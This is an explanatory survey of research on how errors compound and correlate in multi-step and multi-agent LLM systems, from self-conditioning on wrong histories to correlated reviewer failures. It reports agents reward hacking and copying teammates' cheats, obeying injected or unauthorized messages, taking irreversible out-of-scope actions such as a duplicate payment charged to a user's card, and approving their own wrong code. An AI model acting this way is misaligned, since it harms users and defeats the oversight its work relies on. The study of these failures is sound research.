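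The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% and independent errors would reach that point only at turn 69. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Most of the problem came from keeping track of the total, so testing lookup and addition separately would have missed it.

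Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on and the history grew longer and accumulated mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so a wrong total inherited from an earlier turn did not count as a new error. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

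Longer chains reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in their history were correct, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not prevent this decline. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which are trained to reason before they answer, showed no such decline even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An agent that uses tools can't always ignore its earlier results, because later steps may depend on files it has already changed.

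Sinha and colleagues count a run as successful up to a given turn only if it contains no mistakes. Self-conditioning begins after the first mistake, so it can't explain why Qwen3-32B's success rate fell below 50% by turn 15. But accuracy also declines as a run gets longer even when all the earlier turns are correct, and testing only the first turn wouldn't reveal this decline.

Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Nobody had altered the histories of those runs, so this evidence can't rule out task difficulty as the cause.

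### Values that a model copies forward

A wrong value can persist even in a model that hardly ever makes that kind of mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. Each answer had to include a running count of the records. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. Serval then raised the count in the history by 10 a single time, at around step 100. About 20 steps later, all 20 runs were still counting from the wrong value. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

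Putting a block of irrelevant text before each record was enough to make the model miscount at some point in all 20 runs, though any effect on the simple sums in the same answers was too small to detect. The failure rate up to the first counting error was 0.7% per step, but 63% of all answers contained a wrong count because the model kept copying the error forward. The chance of an error-free run depends on the 0.7% rate, so an evaluator who used 63% instead would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 90.

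Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found the same kind of copying in tool calls. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 calls in sequence. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. Another 71 runs produced no code, some because they were aborted during development. In the wrong runs, the tools made no errors. The model had typically passed on an incorrect number, and the error carried into every later result. Pai and Xian could confirm this by introducing the same single error into the real algorithm and computing the resulting code.

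Seven of the long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the algorithm and so omitted all 24 calls in those rounds at once. An evaluator could test each of those calls on its own thousands of times and find nothing wrong.

The role of thinking is less clear here than in the running-total task. Runs usually collapsed within 24 calls when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, whereas the Qwen3 thinking models had kept working without theirs. Deleting earlier reasoning therefore does not always protect against old errors.

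### How one tool call can affect later ones

Tools give an error more ways to reach later steps. For example, an agent refunding a customer might look up the account number, send the payment, update the ledger and email a confirmation.

If the lookup returns the account number of another customer with the same name, the agent uses that number in the next three calls. Each call works as designed. The payment goes through, and the ledger and the email match it. A test of the payment call alone would supply the right account number and record a success.

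The payment also changes something outside the agent's context. If the agent later notices the mistake, correcting its notes doesn't bring the money back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can lead it to repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Isolated tests also miss this route if each starts from a fresh database.

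A broken tool affects every call to it. If the agent's credential for the payment service has expired, all its payments fail. These failures share a common cause rather than spreading from one step to the next. Isolated tests can estimate each call's failure rate correctly, but they don't show that the calls fail together.

A false belief can also stay in an agent's context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A test that started any of those turns from a clean history would leave out the false belief that Alex had received the question. Such a belief may have no visible effect for a while. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) therefore checks separately whether an error remains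 in an agent's memory, whether it appears in ordinary answers, and whether it appears in answers to direct questions.

### One wrong argument in the first call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured the effect of reusing a wrong result. Seven older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and o3-mini, did tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. Each model did the same task with and without an error introduced by software, which replaced an argument in the model's first tool call with a wrong value in a valid format, such as Manchester instead of London. This happened after the model had written the call, so the model could notice the error only from the result.

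Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed a format check, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. That subset better shows what happens once a wrong argument gets through, but the comparison is not cleanly causal because Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the change.

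Two models showed almost no effect, for reasons unrelated to robustness. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so the wrong tool-call argument could not affect those runs.

The agents often failed to recover. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. Recovery also depends on the tools. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later calls may reveal the true state before the error takes effect, only afterward, or never. A recovery rate measured with one set of tools may therefore not hold for another.

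A large effect can be hard to see in ordinary scores. When three language models judged the same answers by majority vote, the estimated increase in errors was only 2.5 percentage points. The judges had descriptions of the tasks but not the correct values, and they marked most answers wrong in both conditions.

### When the history and the database disagree

Sinha and colleagues' task had no files or databases in which an error could persist. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied newer models in environments that have them. They stopped agents partway through their tasks, saved the exact state, changed either the history or the database, and let a model continue.

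One experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped 65 tasks just after the agent's first change to a database. They then varied whether the change was really there and whether the tool's message in the history reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each version and completed these shares of the tasks:

| | Message reports failure | Message reports success |
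|---|---:|---:|
| Change missing from the database | 45.4% | 28.5% |
| Change present in the database | 38.5% | 48.8% |

A missing change lowered success by about 3 points, from 48.8% to 45.4%, when the message was true, but by 20 points when the message falsely reported success. False reports of failure also caused errors. In tasks where the interrupted step had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs when told the step had failed, compared with 4% when told it had succeeded.

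Pakhomov and colleagues eventually tested eight models, and in six of them the effect of a success message clearly depended on the database. The wording of the messages may explain part of the difference, because only the failure message stated outright that no data had changed.

Another of their experiments used a task in which the agent fills a grid by looking up values. They took 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and measured what share of the next two or three squares that needed a correct value received one. Compared with an uninformative note, a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share from 51% to 66%. Rewriting the history to show the agent entering the correct value, while leaving the wrong value in the grid, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Most of that drop was on squares other than the rewritten one, and the researchers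 can't explain why. About 80% of the runs with a rewritten history used all 24 permitted steps, so the step limit may have contributed to the drop.

These results qualify one of Sinha and colleagues' remedies, which was to remove old turns from the context. This improved accuracy in their task, where errors could survive only in the history. If a database also contains the error, removing old turns removes the evidence that something needs fixing. The new experiments did not vary the share of errors in the history, so they do not show whether current models self-condition.

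### Several hazards in the same run

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested whether the effects of separate problems predict their combined effect. They planted up to four hazards in each of 618 AppWorld tasks:

- **Authority:** someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, such as a different password.
- **Injection:** text in a record tells the agent to do something outside the task.
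- **Boundary:** a message asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't require.
- **Fault:** an attempt to change data returns an error that doesn't reveal whether the change took effect.

Sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did matched versions of the tasks with no hazard, with each hazard alone, and with all the hazards that fitted the task, which was usually four. If $r_0$ is the pass rate without hazards and $r_h$ is the rate with hazard $h$ alone, independent effects would give a combined pass rate of

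$$r_0 \prod_{h=1}^{4} \frac{r_h}{r_0}.$$

With the average rates, this is $69.5\% \times 0.542 \times 0.904 \times 0.771 \times 0.814 = 21.4\%$. The same formula applies to the share of runs without "collateral damage", meaning an irreversible effect outside the task's scope. The averages over the 16 models were:

| | Tasks passed | Runs with collateral damage |
|---|---:|---:|
| No hazard | 69.5% | 1.5% |
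| Authority alone | 37.7% | 1.9% |
| Injection alone | 62.8% | 5.9% |
| Boundary alone | 53.6% | 25.2% |
| Fault alone | 56.6% | 3.5% |
| All together, if independent | 21.4% | 30% |
| All together, observed | 31.3% | 20.0% |

(Combining the four damage rates directly gives 33%, but that counts the damage that occurs without any hazard four times.)

The agents did better than expected under independence on both measures, and all 16 models passed more tasks than expected. Lia and Dipta infer that the hazards often cause the same tasks to fail. This would be positive dependence between failures in a series task, where the agent has to get past every hazard to succeed.

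Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. The boundary hazard alone causes collateral damage in 25.2% of runs. If each hazard did as much harm when combined with the others as it does alone, the combined runs would have at least that rate of collateral damage under any form of dependence. The observed rate is 20.0%, which is below this Fréchet-Hoeffding limit. Some of the strongest models also have pass rates above the corresponding upper limit. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.6% of tasks with the authority hazard alone, but 56.0% with all the hazards.

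So the hazards' separate effects must have changed when the hazards were combined. Agents changed data in apps outside the task in 24.5% of runs with the boundary hazard alone, but in 17.9% of the combined runs. Obedience to the authority message fell from 43.1% to 36.5%. Several odd messages at once may have made the agents more careful, or one problem may have kept them from reaching another, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, the transport assumption failed, so the gap between 21.4% and 31.3% doesn't measure correlation alone.

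Some failures seemed to need a combination of hazards, because 18.9% of the failures flagged in combined runs appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. Lia and Dipta call this an upper bound on true interactions, and chance could account for much of it. If an agent obeys a message half the time whether or not other hazards are present, half of its failures in the combined version will have no counterpart in a single matching run. Running the same combined version twice and counting the failures that appear in only one run would show how much of the 18.9% to expect from chance.

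Exposure also varied between models. The authority message reached Claude Fable 5.1 in 96% of combined runs but Qwen3.5 35B in only 50%. A model's failure rate may therefore be low because it often didn't open the email containing the message.

### Limits for rare and severe failures

An experiment that plants an error measures how often harm follows it, but whole-task risk also depends on how often the error occurs without being planted, which the experiment doesn't measure. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) plants wrong identifiers in an agent's history because capable models rarely choose a wrong one unaided in the paper's tasks. In Pakhomov and colleagues' AppWorld experiment, a false report of success lowered task success by 20 percentage points, but all 72 database changes reported as successful in the original runs had taken effect. Zero false reports in 72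 is compatible with a true rate of 4% or of one in a million, so these silent failures could lower average task success by about 0.8 percentage points per change or by almost nothing.

The samples are also too small to detect rare outcomes reliably. Most of the models in Lia and Dipta's study did each task four times, for 2,472 combined runs per model, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs probably wouldn't appear. Researchers also plant errors they can think of and check automatically. A severe failure may need an unusual error at a moment when the agent can't undo its next action, and none of these experiments samples such combinations as often as they naturally occur.

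Pass rates are a poor measure of how severe failures are. Lia and Dipta found that agents obeyed the authority message about as often when doing so moved money or passwords as when it changed something reversible. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned an error, and the agent sent it again without checking whether it had gone through. The duplicate emptied the account, so the agent charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card. The run still passed all eleven requirements of the original task, because the right people had received payments of the right size. Lia and Dipta detected the duplicate only because they had written a separate check for repeated changes.

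## Experiments on several agents that share a model or copy one another

Developers often divide a task among several agents or have one agent check another's work. The agents can then fail together because they run on the same model, even if they never communicate, or because one agent sees another's work and copies it. Researchers have tested for both causes by changing one agent's model or what it sees of the others' work.

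### Two agents and three degrees of sharing

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 short retail and financial missions, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another. A program scored each agent separately, and an agent failed if it broke any firm rule. The researchers registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis before collecting the results.

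The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second agent ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on Ministral 8B (a smaller model from the same vendor) in another 6,000, and on Gemma 3 12B (from a different vendor) in the rest.

| | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both agents fail | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first fails | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second fails | 52 | 757 | 225 |
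| Neither fails | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Observed joint failure rate | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Joint rate if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |
| Phi | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

When both agents used the same model, the first failed 39.4% of missions and the second failed 37.2%. If those failures were independent, both would fail on $0.394 \times 0.372$, or about 15%, of missions. Instead, both failed on about 36%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 90% of those.

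Multiplying the agents' probabilities as if they were independent gives errors in both directions, as the arithmetic for two parts predicts. It overestimates the failure rate of a handoff, which succeeds only if both agents do, giving 61.9% when the true figure is 40.3%. It greatly underestimates the risk that both agents fail when the second serves as a backup, because the second agent succeeded on only 189 (8%) of the 2,366 missions that the first one failed.

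Changing the second agent's model weakened the association between the two agents' failures, lowering the odds ratio from 784 to 131 or 107, depending on the substitute. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a significant reduction for both substitutes in each of the three layouts they tried, and they advise choosing redundant agents that run on different models. But the joint failure rate, which determines the risk of a redundant design, fell by only about 3 percentage points with Gemma and rose by about 2 with Ministral, which failed half its missions. A weaker model can therefore be a worse backup than a second copy of the first agent's model, even though its failures are less strongly linked to the first agent's.

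### Changing the vendor

Bhardwaj and colleagues also predicted that dependence would fall further when the second model came from a different vendor, but it did not do so consistently. In the handoff missions, the log odds ratio fell by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. In the other two layouts it fell by about 0.5, but only one of the two intervals excluded zero.

The researchers reasonably report this as a null result, but all three estimates are in the predicted direction and each condition used only one substitute model. The experiment therefore can't show that vendors make no difference in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. After allowing for features such as accuracy, the difference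 was about 7 percentage points there and 2 on a second leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so better models may not make more independent reviewers.

### Why phi puts the conditions in a different order

The same-vendor pair has a slightly stronger association than the different-vendor pair when measured by the odds ratio (131 against 107), but a weaker one when measured by phi (0.75 against 0.82). Ministral's high failure rate explains the reversal. Ministral failed 51% of missions and Mistral Small failed 39%, so many of Ministral's failures had to occur on missions where Mistral Small succeeded. This limits phi to 0.79 however closely the failures are linked, and the observed 0.75 is close to that limit. Gemma failed about as often as Mistral Small, so phi for that pair could reach 0.98, and the observed 0.82 is well below it.

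Bhardwaj and colleagues made the odds ratio their main measure because it has no such ceiling. They disclose that they chose it after seeing the reversal. The measure they had registered, twice the covariance, also fell significantly from the same-model condition to the different-vendor condition, so the main finding doesn't depend on this choice.

### Shared weaknesses, handoffs and hard missions

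In a handoff, the second agent may fail because it received bad input. To test whether this fully explained why agents failed together, the researchers used two layouts without handoffs. In one, two agents worked on the same mission in parallel. In the other, three agents worked separately and a program took the majority result. Although no agent saw another's output, same-model pairs again failed together more often than mixed pairs.

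The three-agent layout also included a control. Only one agent changed between conditions, and the other two always ran on Mistral Small. The researchers ran the conditions one after another over about four hours instead of mixing them, so something else could also have differed, such as the mix of tasks or the provider's system. Such a difference would probably have changed the association between the two fixed agents, but none of 15 comparisons found a significant change.

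The handoff probably still contributed a good deal to the main result. In a smaller test of 1,901 missions, the first agent ran on Grok 4.5 and the second on Mistral Small. Mistral Small fails about 39% of missions when it works alone, but it failed only 5.9% as the second agent. It apparently reused Grok's correct work on many missions it would otherwise have failed. Testing it alone would therefore have overestimated its failure rate in this system more than sixfold.

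The parallel layouts and the control pair don't rule out uneven task difficulty as a cause of coinciding failures. Every agent in a mission faces the same task, so if most models fail at some kinds of task, failures will coincide across vendors too. That would help explain why the odds ratio is still 107 for models from different vendors. The researchers also limited every reply to 160 tokens, so all the agents would fail together on any task that needs a longer reply.

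### Failure rates near 40% and rare failures

Most failures that matter for safety are much rarer than the ones in this experiment, and predictions about them from the same table vary widely depending on which measure of correlation is held constant. Suppose each agent fails once in 10,000 missions. If phi stays at 0.92, the second agent fails in 92% of the cases where the first does. If the odds ratio stays at 784, it fails in only 7% of those cases. The data don't show which measure, if either, would stay constant.

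The Grok test gives a little evidence at lower failure rates. Grok failed on 33 missions (1.7%), and Mistral Small failed on all 33 of them. If the failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures. But this was a handoff, so propagation alone could have produced the result. Another test, with a model from Meta as the first agent, had only one joint failure and lost two thirds of its missions, mostly to empty replies.

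The main experiment used only small and mid-sized models on two kinds of business task. It also defined failure broadly, so leaving out a required disclaimer counted the same as approving a forbidden transaction. The second agent had its own task and was not asked to find the first agent's mistakes, so the experiment can't measure how often a reviewer misses them.

### Agents that review other agents' code

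In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured that rate for ten coding models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. From each model, they collected 109 wrong implementations that it had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. The reviewers could write and run tests, but Cuadron and Gupta had removed anything that identified which model had written each one.

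None of the ten models was a reliable check. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 92% of the correct implementations but also 77% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 42% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so its approval carried almost no information.

Some models were also worse at catching their own mistakes than other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of others'. But the GPT reviewers also rejected far fewer of their own correct implementations, so a general leniency towards their own style of code explains part of the gap. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference in how often they caught their own mistakes and others'. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about medical images, where models accepted their own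 wrong answers more readily than other models', even though they weren't told who had written them.

These acceptance rates are conditional rates, and they are what an evaluator needs to credit a reviewer:

$$P(\text{bad work gets through}) = P(\text{worker errs}) \times P(\text{reviewer accepts} \mid \text{worker errs}).$$

Suppose a worker submits wrong code 5% of the time and Opus 5.5 reviews it. At Opus 5.5's acceptance rates, 3.8% of all submissions would be wrong but accepted if another model wrote them, and 4.6% if Opus 5.5 did. If the reviewer instead made mistakes 5% of the time, independently of the worker, the figure would be 0.25%.

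### How much a second model adds

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

The apparent benefit of using a different model may simply reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 came within about 4 points of the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant in Song's test. The two models also missed the same errors more often than they would have if their misses were independent. In the run Song used for the comparison, Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. With independent misses, 36% of the errors would have been missed by both models, but the actual share was 43%.

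Giving the reviewer a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, made no significant difference to its score. So hiding the worker's context from the reviewer may do little about weaknesses in the model itself. However, Song's evidence is weaker than that of the other experiments. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, the records of the Opus reviews contain no raw model output, and the errors were planted rather than overlooked by the writer.

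Panels of model judges have the same problem on a larger scale. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average phi of $\bar\varphi$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally noisy:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average phi of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. The effective number of judges describes how noisy the average vote is, not how likely all the judges are to be wrong at once.

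### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all the reviewing experiments, agents could fail together without influencing each other. Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see each other's work in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

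Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of them on GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The agents in those teams had produced the records themselves, so some of the contrast could come from problems that tempt every agent to cheat. Other experiments ruled out this explanation by planting the record. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

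One experiment also found a common cause in the prompt. The team instructions included a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases without seeing anyone else's work, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. An evaluator who saw several teammates cheat could easily mistake the effect of the sentence for imitation.

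Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped later agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated. The reviewer probably caught so many cheats because the violation was plain in the code.

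Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. It reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

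Differences between the problems may partly explain that last comparison, because none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. How far cheating spreads evidently depends a lot on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

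### How imitation differs from a shared model

Sharing a model can make agents' failures coincide without changing how often each agent fails, while imitation makes later agents fail more often. Suppose five agents work in turn, each cheating 4% of the time if all the earlier work is honest and 94% of the time if any earlier agent has cheated. The chance that at least one cheats is 18.5%, the same as if they were independent, because no agent can copy cheating until another has cheated. But the fifth agent cheats 17.6% of the time instead of 4%, and all five cheat in about 3% of runs, compared with one in 10 million if they were independent.

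The effects of a shared model and of imitation therefore require different tests. To find the effect of a shared model, an evaluator can give both agents the same cases separately and count how often both fail. This count misses imitation because neither agent sees the other's work. To include imitation, the evaluator has to run the agents together, with the records, messages and labels they will have in deployment.

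Shared weaknesses and imitation also need different remedies. Changing the model reduces shared weaknesses somewhat, but a different model may still copy what it sees. An agent can imitate only what it is shown, and a developer can withhold some of that. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. A reviewer has to see the work it is checking, but it doesn't need to see that an earlier check accepted it. If several reviewers examine the same work, each should record its verdict before seeing the others', or their agreement may be partly imitation.

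### Failures that belong to no single agent

A team can also fail when every agent does its own part correctly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both.

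Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a model's gap on one task was a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

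The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Coders stayed within their assigned modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice the harm or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but 16% on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. Another language model identified the behaviours from transcripts, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so neither figure is a causal estimate.

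This kind of failure is especially hard to predict from subtask estimates. All eight modules can pass their own tests while the assembled program sends sick patients home, so neither multiplying the module failure rates nor correcting for their correlation would reveal the problem. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone and to make one coder responsible for the complete program's safety, with permission to change any file. On the news task with Opus 4.6, the team was still 8 points below the single agent after both changes.

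## What annotated agent runs show about clustering of errors

Planting an error in a run can show that it causes later ones, but not how often errors cluster in ordinary runs. To find that out, researchers read the records of ordinary runs and mark the wrong steps. The marked steps cluster strongly, but it is much harder to tell how much of the clustering comes from earlier errors causing later ones, how much from hard tasks, and how much from the way people label steps.

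### Labelling steps in 2,518 runs

Rahman and colleagues collected 1,851 runs of terminal work, 565 of software repair and 102 of biology data analysis. They count a step as wrong if the agent made a decision that changes something (merely reading a file doesn't count), the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out recovery, but the agent still solved the task in 343 runs that contained a wrong step, so the annotators must have applied it more loosely.

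Two people independently marked the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77 on whether a run went wrong and 0.73 on where it first did. Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. These are good figures, but they may be slightly inflated, because the annotation screen for the biology runs showed suggestions from language models, and two people who see the same suggestion may agree because of it. The kappas cover only the first mistake. For the later steps of software and terminal runs, the researchers checked and standardised labels from existing datasets.

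Agents recovered after a first mistake 30.5% of the time overall, but 72% of the time in software repair and only 19% in terminal work. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test can expose an error the agent overlooked.

### A two-state model of errors

In software work, as noted earlier, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was therefore about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

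The simplest model of such data is a Markov chain with two states, correct and wrong, in which the chance that the next step is wrong depends only on the current step. Let $a$ be that chance after a correct step and $b$ after a wrong one. A streak of consecutive wrong steps then continues with probability $b$ each time, so its average length is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}.$$

Error streaks last 1.7 steps on average in software work and 2.4 in terminal work. If steps were independent, with the same overall error rates, the averages would be 1.05 and 1.12. Between streaks, the agent takes an average of $1/a$ correct steps, where $a$ is the probability that an error follows a correct step. That is 33 steps in software work and 19 in terminal work.

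In the long run, the chain is in the wrong state for a share $a/(a+1-b)$ of the steps, which is 4.8% for software and 11.2% for terminal work. The actual shares were 4.3% and 10.9%. This match isn't evidence for the model, because in any sequence of steps the number of switches from correct to wrong differs by at most one from the number of switches back, so the predicted and actual shares must be nearly equal.

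Error streaks are short even in terminal work. In the chain model, the extra risk after an error is multiplied by $b - a$ with each further step. Five steps after an error, the chance of another is about 15%, not far above the long-run rate of 11%.

This is compatible with terminal runs rarely recovering, because the labels describe the agent's decisions rather than the state of the task. An agent that carefully builds on a file it corrupted ten steps ago still counts as taking correct steps. In about 84% of the software and terminal runs that failed, the last step counted as correct. An evaluator who wants to know whether the work is still sound needs a model that tracks the damage, such as the one with clean, faulty and broken states described earlier.

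Rahman and colleagues also had language models classify each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. Two models agreed on this classification with a kappa of 0.64. The fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 46% in the middle and 39% in the last. The decline is smaller under the chain, where the share of wrong steps that start a new streak in a 30-step terminal run is 48% in the first third and 42% in the other two. Starting a streak is not quite the same as being a fresh mistake, but the continued fall in the annotated runs suggests either that errors affect steps well beyond the next one, or that late mistakes come mostly from runs that were going badly anyway.

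### Runs with different error rates

The chain does make one prediction that the data can contradict. If every run had the same $a$, a run of $N$ steps would contain no wrong step with probability $(1-a)^N$. The step and run counts from Rahman and colleagues allow a comparison:

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average steps per run | 30 | 31 |
| Error-free runs if steps were independent | 26% | 3% |
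| Error-free runs under the two-state chain | 40% | 18% |
| Error-free runs according to the labels | 54% | 55% |

The errors occur in fewer runs than the chain predicts, which would happen if some tasks or agents had much higher error rates than others. The comparison is rough because runs differ in length, which raises the predicted share of error-free runs. About half of the error-free terminal runs failed their task, so the annotators may have missed some mistakes. If every failed run had contained a mistake, about 28% of terminal runs would be error-free, and differences in length might explain the remaining gap from the prediction.

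Uneven difficulty can produce the whole ratio without any spreading. Suppose 90% of steps belong to easy tasks, where each step is wrong 1% of the time, and 10% belong to hard tasks, where each is wrong 50% of the time. Within a task, the steps are independent. Here are the expected counts for 100,000 pairs of consecutive steps:

| | Pairs | First step wrong | Both wrong | Only second wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
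| Easy tasks | 90,000 | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Hard tasks | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| All tasks | 100,000 | 5,900 | 2,509 | 3,391 |

After a wrong step, the next step is wrong in 2,509 of 5,900 cases, or 42.5%. After a correct step, the next step is wrong in 3,391 of 94,100 cases, or 3.6%. An error is about 12 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, although no error in the example affects another.

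Real tasks are probably not divided so sharply. Terminal runs with at least one mistake averaged 7.5 wrong steps, well short of half. Errors therefore probably spread to some extent, and the experiments with planted errors also support this.

Anyone with the step labels could estimate how much of the clustering comes from differences between runs by shuffling the labels within each run and recomputing the ratio. Shuffling preserves the number of errors in each run, so any excess above one that remains must come from differences between runs. The excess that shuffling removes would come from the order of the steps, although several hard steps in a row in the middle of a task would still look like errors spreading from one step to the next.

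Pooling task types in the same data gives a misleading result. Across all runs, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered less often than agents that didn't. Within software repair, however, both groups recovered 76% of the time, and within terminal work, agents that noticed recovered 18% of the time, compared with 16% for those that didn't. The pooled rates differ because agents noticed more of their mistakes in terminal work, where recovery was rare whether they noticed or not.

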